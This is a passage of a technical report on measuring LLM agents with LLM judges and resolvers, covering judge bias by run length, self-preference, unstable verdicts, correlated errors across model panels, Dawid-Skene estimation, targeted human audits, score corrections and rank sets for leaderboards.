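A judge's error rates can differ by agent even when it doesn't know which agent it is marking. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) reports that three of the AgentRewardBench judges had a sensitivity between 0.84 and 0.88 on the shortest third of runs. On the longest third, which includes runs that reached the length limit, their sensitivity was between 0.18 and 0.48. An agent that needs long runs to succeed would therefore lose much of its credit.

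Ameur and colleagues took these figures from an earlier analysis and didn't rerun it. They add that length may not be the cause, since long runs may also involve harder tasks or more confusing pages. GPT-4o's sensitivity over all runs was still above 80%, which suggests that few of the successful runs were long.

The same analysis tested whether error rates carry over between agents. It estimated the rates from three agents and used them to correct the fourth agent's score. The corrected scores were off by −18.6 to +9.7 points.

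Ameur and colleagues also derive the size of this error. Let s₀ and t₀ be the judge's average sensitivity and specificity on the calibration runs, and J₀ = s₀ + t₀ − 1. Let s_A and t_A be its averages on agent A's own successes and failures. With enough data, the corrected score for A is too high by

B_A = [θ_A(s_A − s₀) + (1 − θ_A)(t₀ − t_A)] / J₀

If A is truly better than B, the corrected scores put B ahead exactly when

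B_B − B_A > θ_A − θ_B

Suppose a judge recognises 88% of successes in short runs and 36% in long ones, close to GPT-4o's figures, and has a specificity of 0.90 for both lengths. In the calibration sample, 30% of successes are long, so the overall sensitivity is s₀ = 0.724 and J₀ = 0.624. Agent A succeeds on 60% of tasks and Agent B on 50%. Half of A's successes are long, compared with a tenth of B's.

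| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 60% | 50% |
| Judge's sensitivity on this agent's successes | 0.62 | 0.828 |
| Marked right | 41.2% | 46.4% |
| Error after correction | −10 points | +8.3 points |
| Corrected success rate | 50% | 58.3% |

The two errors differ by 18.3 points, more than A's true lead of 10, so B ranks above A. The judge applied the same standard to both agents on runs of the same length, and hiding the agents' names would not have changed the result.

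Ameur and colleagues then tested the correction on four agents in a partly simulated benchmark. Even with the exact average error rates for the calibration runs, the corrected scores were off by up to 24.5 points and never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 repetitions. Scores based on random human audits of each agent's runs did far better. The simulation shows that the problem can be severe under the conditions they chose, but they acknowledge that its severity for real agents with a live judge remains to be measured.

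### Do judges favour their own answers?

Some differences in error rates between agents depend on who wrote the answer. *Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own output, or that of related models, too highly. It usually means a lower specificity for the judge's own answers. If a judge catches 95% of other agents' wrong answers but only 80% of its own, and 60% of its own answers are right, self-preference adds 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06, or 6 percentage points, to its score.

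The simplest measure of a judge's bias toward its own answers is how often it picks them over a rival's. But its answers may really be better, especially if the judge is the strongest model in the test. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) makes this objection to earlier work. It compares a judge's scores for its own answers with reference judgments of their quality and counts only the excess as bias.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of answers to medical questions, instead holds the answer fixed and compares the rank a judge gives its own answer with the rank outside judges give it. In its single-turn test, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did. Removing the scoring rubric didn't weaken this bias, and hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of it, so the judges apparently favoured the answers themselves, with or without the names.

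This method depends on the outside judges being right. If a model gives an unusual but correct answer and the panel wrongly rejects it, the model's correct judgment will look like bias.

Hard questions are another difficulty, because a judge that can't solve one may pick its own wrong answer more or less at random. For such cases, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a stricter comparison, which tests whether the judge favours its own wrong answer more than it favours a similarly wrong answer from a model of about the same ability.

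Some judges underrate their own answers. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 chatbot prompts, *UDA* (2025) found that judges' bias towards their own answers, relative to other judges, ranged from −38% to +90%. Revealing the models' names reduced self-preference in large models and increased it in small ones. In the tests described earlier in this section, some judges were also harsher on models from their own developer. GPT-4o ranked its own web agent below Qwen's on WebArena, and Gemma 4 passed 75% of Gemma 3's right answers in biology but 98% of Qwen's. A shared developer is therefore a reason to check a judge's marks for bias, but the bias could go in either direction.

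### Verdicts that change between runs

A judge's verdict can also change when the same comparison is repeated. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to choose the better of two answers to each of 29 questions, and repeated every comparison 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict on that question. Most of the variation came from about half of the questions. The answers were deliberately close in quality, so verdicts may vary less on a typical benchmark. Setting the models' temperature to zero, which is supposed to remove randomness from their output, cut the rate to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other.

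Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran a larger test at temperature zero, with four judges, ten candidate models and ten runs of each comparison. The flip rate, defined here as the chance that two runs disagree, ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on Arena-Hard to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another chatbot test, AlpacaEval 2. Because of that definition, these rates aren't directly comparable with Yagubyan's figure.

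Most of this instability averaged out over hundreds of prompts. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, 4.9% of Arena-Hard verdicts flipped, but the same models made up the top three and the top five in all ten runs. With Sonnet 4.5 as judge, the top three differed in more than half of the pairs of runs.

Changing the judge altered the rankings much more than rerunning the same judge did. On Arena-Hard, Kendall's tau between two runs of the same judge averaged 0.96 for Gemini and 0.92 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Between those two judges it was 0.42, so they ordered about 29% of model pairs differently. Ayyagari cautions that a length limit cut off some of the candidates' answers, which the judges may have penalised differently. One disagreement looks like self-preference, though the cut-off answers might also explain it. Gemini was the only judge to rank Gemini 2.5 Pro above Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, while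 all three Claude judges preferred Qwen.

A judge can be consistent and still be wrong. For example, a judge that always chose the longer answer would never contradict itself. Ayyagari compared the judges with each other and not with human verdicts, so Haiku's very low flip rate doesn't show that its rankings were the best. Yagubyan found that the majority of 11 runs matches the majority of 50 runs 95% of the time on average, and treated the remaining mismatches as incorrect outcomes. But the 50-run majority is only the verdict the judge gives most often, which can be wrong.

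### Why averaging removes only the random part

Averaging repeated runs helps when a judge's mistakes are equally likely in either direction. If they go more often in one direction, the average settles on the wrong value. Running the judge in Schultzberg's example a hundred times on the same answers would bring the measured gap closer to −0.25 points, although the true gap is +2.

Majority votes can even increase the error, because they make the judge's more common verdict more likely, whether it is right or wrong. Suppose a judge passes a particular wrong answer 70% of the time. The majority of three runs will pass it 78% of the time, and the majority of 11 runs 92% of the time. If the judge passed it only 30% of the time, the majority of 11 runs would pass it 8% of the time.

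Ameur and colleagues point out that voting can therefore raise or lower the bias between agents. In the example with long and short runs, suppose each verdict independently has the stated chance of being correct. A majority vote of 11 verdicts would then recognise 99.9% of short successes, up from 88%, but only 17% of long ones, down from 36%. Agent A, whose successes are often long, would be at an even greater disadvantage. If the judge instead missed the same long successes every time, voting would have no effect.

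Some one-sided errors become random if the evaluator varies the conditions between runs. A judge that prefers whichever answer comes first will favour each agent equally often if the order is random. The evaluator can also vary the wording of the judge's instructions. When Yagubyan rephrased them without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases.

Varying the order doesn't help if the judge prefers something in the answer itself. In Yagubyan's test, which ran each of 29 questions 50 times, GPT-4o-mini favoured answer A on 21 questions. Yagubyan interprets this as a preference for the first position, but acknowledges that the judge may have been favouring its own work, because GPT-4o-mini had also written every answer A.

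## Finding wrong labels with several resolvers and few human checks

Running the same resolver again cannot remove a mistake that it makes every time, but a different resolver may not make that mistake. When two resolvers give different answers to the same question, at least one is wrong, so benchmark makers can use several resolvers to find doubtful labels and ask people to check only some of the questions. This works badly if the resolvers tend to make the same mistakes.

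### When repeated labels help

Researchers studied repeated labelling long before language models, because crowd workers label data cheaply but make many mistakes. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, calculated how much a majority vote improves on a single labeller. If three labellers are each right with probability p and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

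q = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three labellers are each right 70% of the time, their majority answer is right 78% of the time. If each is right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97% of the time, so adding eight more labellers can raise accuracy by less than three percentage points.

Voting helps less when the labellers differ in skill. If their accuracies are 70%, 80% and 90%, the majority is right 90.2% of the time, barely better than the best labeller alone. If they are 65%, 80% and 95%, the majority is right 91% of the time, which is worse than the best labeller alone.

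Sheng and colleagues also compared buying more labels with buying more examples to train a classifier. They simulated labellers who were right 60% of the time, and assumed that a new example cost three times as much as a label. Five labels per example beat one label per example on 11 of 12 datasets. The simulated errors were independent, but Sheng and colleagues expected real labellers to make correlated ones. Forecasting questions are also expensive, so a second resolution could be worth buying despite Dorner and Hardt's advice, provided it adds independent information.

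### Estimating the answers and the error rates together

A majority vote gives every resolver the same weight. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method that weights resolvers by accuracy, even when nobody knows the true answers. Dawid and Skene designed it for patient records, which may differ from one observer to another.

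The true answers and the resolvers' error rates are both unknown, but each can be used to estimate the other. The method starts with a guess. It then alternates between counting each resolver's mistakes against the current answers and using the resulting error rates to calculate the most likely answers, until the results stop changing. The table shows a made-up example with three resolvers and five questions.

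| Question | A | B | C | Chance of YES at the start | After one round | After two rounds | True answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | YES | YES | YES | 100% | 96% | 97% | YES |
| 2 | NO | NO | NO | 0% | 4% | 3% | NO |
| 3 | YES | YES | NO | 67% | 85% | 94% | YES |
| 4 | NO | NO | YES | 33% | 15% | 6% | YES |
| 5 | YES | NO | NO | 33% | 26% | 26% | NO |

The starting guess is the share of resolvers that answered YES. The accuracy step (the M-step) then estimates each resolver's accuracy as the average chance that its answers are right. For A this is (1 + 1 + 2/3 + 2/3 + 1/3)/5 = 73%. For B it is 80% and for C 67%.

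The answer step (the E-step) uses these accuracies to update the chance of YES. Each resolver's answer multiplies the odds of that answer by a/(1 − a), where a is the resolver's accuracy. This factor is 2.75 for A, 4 for B and 2 for C. On question 3, A and B answered YES and C answered NO, so the odds of YES are 2.75 × 4 / 2 = 5.5, or a chance of 85%.

The next round raises A's estimated accuracy to 77% and B's to 87%, and lowers C's to 59%. With more rounds, the estimates settle at 80%, 100% and 60%, and the method assigns 100% probability to each answer it chooses.

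This simplified version gives each resolver a single accuracy and assumes that YES and NO are equally common. The full method also estimates the share of YES answers and each resolver's separate error rates on true YES and true NO questions, so it can represent a resolver that often misses events. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes the same two steps for language models that label text, and recommends the method when models may have different systematic biases.

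Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020) note in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* that the method often estimates error rates of exactly 0 or 1, which are rarely plausible. Resolver B's 100% is an example, since five questions are too few to show that a resolver never errs. The paper's software avoids such extremes by starting from a weak assumption that each rater is right about 60% of the time.

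### What happens when resolvers share a mistake

The method gets question 3 right and question 4 wrong, with the same confidence in both, because on each question A and B agree and C disagrees. Suppose that on question 4, A and B both searched for news of an event, found none and recorded NO, although the event had happened.

The estimated accuracies are wrong too. B and C were each right on four questions and A on three, but the method ranks C last, partly because C was the only resolver to get question 4 right.

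The method fails here because it assumes that resolvers' errors are independent given the true answer. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the key assumption and describes it as a simplification that has still proved very useful. If it holds, two fairly accurate resolvers will rarely be wrong together, so their agreement is strong evidence that they are right. But if A and B are copies of the same model, their agreement may be weak evidence.

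With only three resolvers, the votes can't show whether the assumption holds. Three yes-or-no answers can form eight patterns, so the data give seven independent frequencies. The full method uses all seven to estimate seven quantities (two error rates for each resolver and the share of YES answers), so none are left to test the assumption.

The method can also be overconfident when people reasonably disagree. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied it to two datasets of human safety ratings for chatbot conversations. The method was more than 99% confident on 92% of the items in one dataset and 98% in the other, because it treated minority opinions as mistakes. It could be just as confident about other disputed questions, such as whether Zelensky wore a suit.

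### Nine judges, about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much independent information a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven developers classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

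The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this to a number of effective votes, where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The panel's average error therefore varies by chance about as much as the average error of 2.18 independent judges would. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the equivalent number of independent judges above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

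The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. On three other tests, the best judge beat the panel by between 2.5 and 6.5 points, although identifying the best judge requires correct answers. Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7% on the main test, below the simple majority, and its largest gain on the other tests was 0.8 points.

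All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs (5.1%). Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. The judges all gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them (9.1%).

Using models from several developers helped little. The correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different ones. The highest was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. FutureSearch's resolver combines newer models from the same two families.

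Some of these shared errors may not be real errors, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed and counted a judge as wrong even when it sided with a large minority. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes. The judges also classified sentences without looking anything up, so a panel of web-research agents could be more or less independent than these judges were.

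### Judges of different designs

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested whether a resolver with a different design is more likely to make different mistakes. They compared two "decision models", which give a probability for each permitted answer and write no text, with three ordinary language models on tasks such as grading essays and chatbot replies.

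The language models gave the same wrong grade in 96.0% of their verdicts on the 84 most confident errors that one decision model, Jev, had made on graded scales. If the errors had been independent, the expected rate would have been 50.3%. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

Many of these cases were hard to judge, since human raters had also disagreed about most of Jev's confident errors. Even so, a benchmark that used the language models to check Jev's most confident answers would have found very few of its mistakes.

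Several models can give the same wrong answer even when another model gives the right one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right.

### Why pairwise correlations are not enough

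The exact correlation between every pair of resolvers isn't enough to work out how often all of them are wrong on the same question. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) uses a classical result in probability to show this for any group of three or more models. The table gives an example with three resolvers and 1,000 questions. In both columns, each resolver is wrong on 45 questions and each pair is wrong together on 15, so every correlation is 0.30.

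| Number of questions | Mistakes shared by two resolvers | Mistakes shared by all three |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one resolver wrong | 45 | 90 |
| Exactly two wrong | 45 | 0 |
| All three wrong | 0 | 15 |
| Resolvers disagree | 90 | 90 |

If the majority answer becomes the label and people check all 90 disputed questions, they find all 45 wrong labels in the left column but none in the right column, where the majority was correct on every disputed question and all 15 wrong labels were unanimous. Each pair of resolvers disagrees on 60 questions in both columns, so you can't tell from disagreement counts which column is real.

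Chen also found that all 67 models in one test got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The observed rate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 3.0% to 8.1%, and any errors in the test's answer key would have inflated it.

Question format also mattered. At least one model answered each of 130 multiple-choice science questions correctly, but when models had to answer 79 of these questions in their own words, every model failed on the same 10. Chen attributes this to guessing, since when many models choose from a few options, one is likely to guess correctly. Yes-or-no resolutions offer the same chance of a lucky guess, but resolvers that all record NO after an empty search aren't guessing, so they can all be wrong on the same question.

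### Disagreement among FutureSearch's resolvers

FutureSearch's three Gemini 3 Pro agents disagreed on 131 questions. The two agents with identical prompts disagreed with each other on 70, and the other two pairs disagreed on 100 and 102. If one agent had disagreed with the other two on every one of the 131 questions, there would be two pairwise disagreements per question, or 262 in total. The reported counts add up to 272, which implies that all three agents differed on ten questions, perhaps because one gave no usable answer. On the other 121, the agent with its own prompt was alone 61 times, and the identically prompted agents were alone 29 and 31 times.

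The differently prompted agent may have been less accurate, or the other two may have outvoted it by making the same mistakes. Dawid and Skene's method would treat it as less accurate. Either way, its prompt helped by exposing more doubtful questions. If all three agents had used the same prompt and each pair had disagreed on 70 questions, only about 105 questions would have been in dispute.

Claude Opus 4.5, which settled the disputed questions, overruled the Gemini majority on about 31 of them and made all five annulments. It did not review the questions on which the Gemini agents agreed, and Bosse and colleagues acknowledge that voting cannot entirely eliminate failures that models share.

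Disagreement does give a minimum number of mistakes. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) shows how to calculate such limits without knowing any correct answers. If two agents disagree on 70 questions, they must have made at least 70 mistakes between them, so at least one of them was wrong on 35 or more. Likewise, the three Gemini agents made at least 141 mistakes, one for each of the 121 questions and two for each of the ten. That is an average of at least 47 each, or 3.1% of the questions. The majority vote or Opus may have corrected many of these mistakes.

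Agreement between resolvers doesn't limit how many mistakes they could have made. The Gemini agents were unanimous on 1,368 questions, but their answers alone can't show whether they made no mistakes on those questions or hundreds. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves a similar result for numerical scores. If every judge overrates an answer by the same amount, the scores are identical to those accurate judges would give a better answer, and telling the two cases apart requires information from outside the panel.

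A human expert can supply that information, but when the expert is wrong, accurate resolvers all appear to be wrong on the same question. Afrin and Shihab show that a second source of correct answers can remove this distortion, provided its errors are independent of the first source's. The errors of two experts who rely on the same search results might not be independent.

### Choosing which questions people check

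**Random questions.** Checking a random sample of questions gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate but finds wrong labels inefficiently. If 5% of the labels are wrong, an expert who checks 100 questions will find about five.

Checking only the questions on which resolvers disagree usually finds more mistakes per hour, but it misses every mistake that the resolvers share. Sheng and colleagues simulated a similar strategy of requesting extra labels for the examples whose existing labels were most evenly split. In the long run it did worse than spreading the labels equally across all examples. It kept relabelling a small group of examples and never returned to those whose labels were unanimous but wrong.

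Sheng and colleagues did better by treating a few matching labels as uncertain. If three independent labellers are each right 60% of the time and all say YES, they have only a 77% chance of being right when both answers are equally likely beforehand. Taking this uncertainty into account, along with a classifier's own predictions, raised the trained classifiers' average accuracy to 79.5%, from 73.7% with equal labelling. Extra labels exposed mistakes in these simulations because the errors were independent, whereas extra runs of Gemini might repeat the original mistake.

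Checking only disputed questions can also leave a ranking biased. The wrong labels that remain are those on which all the resolvers agreed, and an agent that tends to make the same mistakes as the resolvers will keep the points it gained from those labels.

A benchmark maker can combine the two approaches by randomly sampling both disputed and undisputed questions. Suppose an expert checks 65 of FutureSearch's 131 disputed questions and finds 13 wrong labels (20%), then checks 100 of the 1,368 undisputed ones and finds 3 (3%). The estimated total is 0.20 × 131 + 0.03 × 1,368 = 67 wrong labels, or 4.5% of the set. About 41 of the 67 would be on undisputed questions. Dividing the 16 errors found by the 165 questions checked would give 9.7%, more than twice the right estimate.

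**Questions that one agent failed.** A developer who reviews its own agent's failures will find some wrong labels and may ask the benchmark's maintainers to correct them. The corrected scores can be unfair even if every correction is justified. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and 50 random wrong labels. Agent A's true accuracy is 80%, agent B's is 81%, and their errors are independent. The table shows their expected scores after people check different sets of questions and correct every wrong label they find.

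| Questions checked | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 77.9% |
| 230 at random | 77.7% | 78.6% |
| The 230 that A appeared to fail | 81.0% | 80.4% |
| The 314 on which A and B gave different answers | 77.0% | 78.0% |
| All 1,000 | 80.0% | 81.0% |

B, the better agent, is ahead before any checking. Checking only A's failures puts A ahead, even though every correction is accurate. A gave the true answer to 40 of the 50 wrongly labelled questions, and it gains a point for each when the labels are corrected. On the other 10, A gave the same wrong answer as the key. These count as successes, so nobody checks them, and A keeps 10 points for wrong answers. B gains less because the corrections are all on questions that A got right, and B got only 81% of those right.

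Nahum and colleagues introduced a similar bias when they corrected four text datasets, because their experts reviewed only labels that four of the ranked models had jointly contradicted. With Brier scores, this bias would arise if a developer asked for checks only on the questions where its agent scored worst.

Checking the questions that A and B answered differently restores the true gap of one point. Many wrong labels remain, but they are on questions where A and B gave the same answer, so they don't affect the gap. When agents give probabilities, two forecasts rarely match exactly, so people could start with the questions where the forecasts differ most.

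## Correcting scores and reporting ranks when some labels are wrong

People can check only some of a benchmark's labels, so many wrong ones remain. Benchmark makers can still adjust agents' scores for errors they haven't found, either by assuming error rates for the resolver or by estimating from a random audit how far off the recorded scores are.

### Correcting for known error rates

Natarajan and colleagues derived a formula that removes the average effect of label errors when training classifiers. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, applied it to forecasts. As before, ρ₁ is the chance that the resolver records a true YES as NO, and ρ₀ the chance that it records a true NO as YES. S(p, YES) and S(p, NO) are the scores a forecast p would get under each answer. The corrected scores are

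if the resolver recorded YES: [(1 − ρ₀) × S(p, YES) − ρ₁ × S(p, NO)] / (1 − ρ₁ − ρ₀)

if the resolver recorded NO: [(1 − ρ₁) × S(p, NO) − ρ₀ × S(p, YES)] / (1 − ρ₁ − ρ₀)

Suppose the resolver mislabels 10% of questions whose true answer is YES and 2% of those whose true answer is NO, and an agent forecasts a 70% chance of YES. Its ordinary Brier score is 0.09 if the answer is YES and 0.49 if it is NO. The corrected score is (0.98 × 0.09 − 0.10 × 0.49) / 0.88 = 0.045 for a recorded YES and (0.90 × 0.49 − 0.02 × 0.09) / 0.88 = 0.499 for a recorded NO. If the true answer is YES, the resolver records YES 90% of the time, so the expected corrected score is 0.9 × 0.045 + 0.1 × 0.499 = 0.09, the same as the ordinary score with a correct label.

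A corrected score on a single question can be negative, although an ordinary Brier score never is. For example, a forecast of 90% gets −0.08 when the resolver records YES. Corrected scores are meaningful only when averaged over many questions.

This correction can put agents back in the right order because the adjustment depends on each forecast. The correction for per-answer grading can't do that if it uses the same error rates for every agent. In the earlier example of a bold and a cautious agent, random errors at a rate of 4.9% put the cautious agent ahead, 0.153 to 0.160. The corrected scores average out to the true ones, 0.132 for the cautious agent and 0.129 for the bold one.

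The correction adds noise. In the example with the 70% forecast, the two possible scores are 0.40 apart before correction and 0.455 after it. Correction multiplies the gap by 1/(1 − ρ₁ − ρ₀) and the variance by the square of that, so a corrected score here needs roughly 29% more questions to be as precise as an uncorrected one. If the resolver got 40% of YES answers and 10% of NO answers wrong, a corrected score would need about four times as many questions as an uncorrected one.

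Nobody knows the error rates exactly. The correct answer was probably YES for about 29 of the 100 questions that FutureSearch's expert checked, and the resolver recorded one of those as NO. With a uniform prior, ρ₁ could be anywhere from 0.8% to 17%.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, measured how much uncertainty about a judge's error rates weakens tests of whether a model's failure rate is below a set limit. They estimated the error rates from 100 human-labelled answers and then used the judge's marks on 10,000 others. Every practical method they tried did worse than a test that used the exact error rates. By their formula, if the limit is 25% and the judge catches 90% of failures but also flags 10% of successes, about 98% of the variance comes from the human-labelled sample, so adding more judge marks would hardly help.

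Liu and Chen also show how to estimate the error rates without correct answers, from how often one, two and three forecasters say YES to the same question. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a test of this approach on forecasts of whether published studies would replicate, for questions that never resolved. Like Dawid and Skene's method, the approach can fail when forecasters make the same mistakes. The estimated rates approach the true ones only as the numbers of questions and forecasters grow (*Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, 2019).

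### When the correction makes things worse

The formula also assumes that the resolver's error rates are the same on every question with a given true answer. If the resolver errs more often on obscure events, the corrected scores are still biased when agents do unusually well or badly on those questions.

In the earlier test of 1,000 questions with 50 wrong labels, agent B shared many of the resolver's mistakes. Agent A's true accuracy was 80% and B's was 76%, but their measured accuracies were 77% and 79%. Correcting both with the true label error rate of 5% gives (0.77 − 0.05) / 0.9 = 80% for A, which is right, and (0.79 − 0.05) / 0.9 = 82.2% for B, which is further from its true accuracy than the uncorrected 79%. The correction therefore increases B's false lead from 2 points to 2.2.

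In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) found a much larger effect of this kind in real data. They compared seven language models with crowd workers at labelling online comments as toxic or not, using 1.25 million news comments and several smaller datasets. Toxicity falls by 0.12 percentage points with each deeper level of replies when measured with the crowd's labels, but rises by 0.93 points when measured with Claude Haiku 5.5's labels.

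The main reason is that Haiku tends to mistake the word "you" for a sign of toxicity. It flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments with no second-person words but 51% of those with four or more, and deeper replies contain more such words. The standard correction divides the trend by about 0.46, the difference between the share of toxic comments that Haiku flags and the share of non-toxic ones it flags. Random errors shrink a trend, and the correction would reverse that. But most of Haiku's trend came from its errors, and the correction more than doubled the trend, to 2.02 points per level.

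In 56% of the 441 combinations of labeller, dataset and trend, the correction moved the result further from the one based on human labels. In each of the seven sets of comments, one of which was a sample from another, even the labeller that agreed best with people distorted at least one result by more than three standard errors. On Wikipedia discussion pages, the best labeller agreed with people almost perfectly (κ = 0.91) but still understated a rise of 7.27 points per level by 0.54.

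Yue and Vance compared groups of comments and treated the crowd's labels as correct, but the same arithmetic applies to a leaderboard of agents.

### Adding a random audit

An audit avoids assumptions about where the resolver goes wrong. *Prediction-powered inference* uses the recorded answers on every question and corrects the result with human answers on a random sample:

estimated score = average recorded score on all questions + average of (checked score − recorded score) on the audited questions

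In the test with 1,000 questions, A scores 2 points below B on the recorded answers. Suppose an expert checks 200 random questions and finds 10 wrong labels, with only A right on eight of them and only B right on the other two. Each correction moves the gap by two questions, in A's favour for the eight and in B's favour for the other two. The net change is 12 questions in 200, or 6 points in A's favour, so the estimated gap is −2 + 6 = +4 points. This estimate matches the true gap because the sample has the same mix of errors as the whole test.

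This estimate would vary from sample to sample, with a standard error of about 2.8 points, slightly worse than the 2.5 points from using only the 200 checked answers. The resolver is wrong so often on the questions that separate these two agents that its labels add more noise than information. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) describes the standard remedy, a weighted average of the two estimates. The best weights here are about 38% for the prediction-powered estimate and 62% for the one from checked answers alone, which lowers the standard error to 2.3 points.

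*Augmented inverse-probability weighting* lets the auditor check some questions more often than others:

estimated score = (1/N) × Σ [mᵢ + (Rᵢ/φᵢ) × (Yᵢ − mᵢ)]

Here N is the number of questions, mᵢ is a prediction of the agent's correct score on question i, and Yᵢ is the agent's score according to the expert's check. Rᵢ is 1 if the expert checked the question and 0 otherwise, and φᵢ is the probability of a check, which the auditor set in advance. A prediction error found on a question that had a 20% chance of being checked counts five times, to stand in for similar errors on unchecked questions. The simplest choice for mᵢ is the recorded score.

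The estimate is right on average even if the predictions are poor. This requires that every question has some chance of being checked, that nobody uses a question's own check to predict its score, and that the human answers are correct.

Ameur and colleagues tested this method in November 2026 on the four partly simulated agents for which the ordinary correction was off by up to 24.5 percentage points. With a random audit of each agent's runs, the largest bias was below 0.3 points. The 95% intervals calculated with the audit contained the true success rate about 94% to 95% of the time, compared with 1.6% for those from the ordinary correction.

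They also tried measuring the judge's error rates separately for 48 types of run. With 600 human labels to calibrate the judge, the average error was 18.8 points, and with 4,800 it was still 7.7. Auditing a random 12% of the runs being scored kept the average error at about 2 points. But these were simulations that assumed the human labels were correct, and an audit can't remove mistakes that experts share with the resolver.

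### How much human work a resolver can save

Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on how far a model's marks can reduce the human work. Let c be the correlation between the model's marks and the true marks for one agent. Even with unlimited marks from the model, n random human checks are worth at most

n / (1 − c²)

human checks without it. If the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the evaluated agent is right, c² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at best double the value of each human check. An audit of 500 answers would be worth at most 1,000.

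The actual gain is often smaller. If a judge and an agent are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and err independently, c² is 0.39 and 500 checks are worth about 820. In experiments on exam questions and chatbot answers, Dorner and colleagues found that ordinary right-or-wrong marks more than doubled the value of the human labels only when a leading model judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

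The limit is looser when judging is easier than the task. If a judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the agent, the bound for prediction-powered inference is 2/ε, so with a judge that makes half as many mistakes, each check is worth at most four checks without the judge. Resolving a forecasting question is usually much easier than forecasting it, because the event has already happened. For an agent with 80% accuracy and a resolver that errs independently on 4.9% of questions, each check is worth about 3.8 checks without the resolver.

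These figures are for the accuracy of a single agent. The saving in human checks can be much smaller for the gap between two agents, which depends only on the questions they answered differently. In the example with agents A and B, c² for the gap is about 0.15, so using the resolver's labels helps only as much as adding 17% more human checks.

### Reporting ranks as ranges

An audited leaderboard often cannot separate agents with similar scores. A *rank set* lists every position an agent could hold given the evidence. The agent's best position is one plus the number of agents that are clearly better, and its worst is the total number of agents minus the number that are clearly worse.

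In *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024) used a small number of human comparisons and many made by a model to give each chatbot a rank set, which is a set of positions it might hold in the ranking. With enough comparisons, the probability that every set contains its chatbot's true position is one the user chooses, such as 95%. In their tests, rank sets based only on a model's comparisons often conflicted with people's preferences.

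Evaluators can account for label error by requiring a larger lead before calling an agent clearly better. On BTF-2, FutureSearch's set of past questions, the published interval for Opus 4.6's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro extends about 0.010 Brier points either way. If the other pairs among the five agents tested are about as uncertain, the margin must be about 0.014 to cover all ten comparisons at once.

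Label error can increase this margin by as much as 2eδ, where e is the share of flipped labels and δ is the largest plausible difference between the probabilities that two agents gave to the wrong answers. If δ is 15 percentage points, the total margin is 0.020 when 2% of the labels are flipped and 0.028 when 4.9% are.

| Agent | Rank set with sampling error only, or with 2% of labels flipped | Rank set with 4.9% of labels flipped |
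|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch Agent | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2–4 | 1–5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3–5 | 2–5 |
| Grok 4.20 | 4–5 | 3–5 |

A label error rate of 2% doesn't widen any of the sets, because the leaderboard already can't separate neighbouring agents. At 4.9%, Gemini could rank anywhere from first to last.

The value of δ has to come from outside the leaderboard, for example from an audit. Ameur and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which each agent's score was known only to lie within a range. Rank sets that allowed for the whole range contained all the true positions in every simulation, while sets based on the middle of each range did so in only 3.7% of them.

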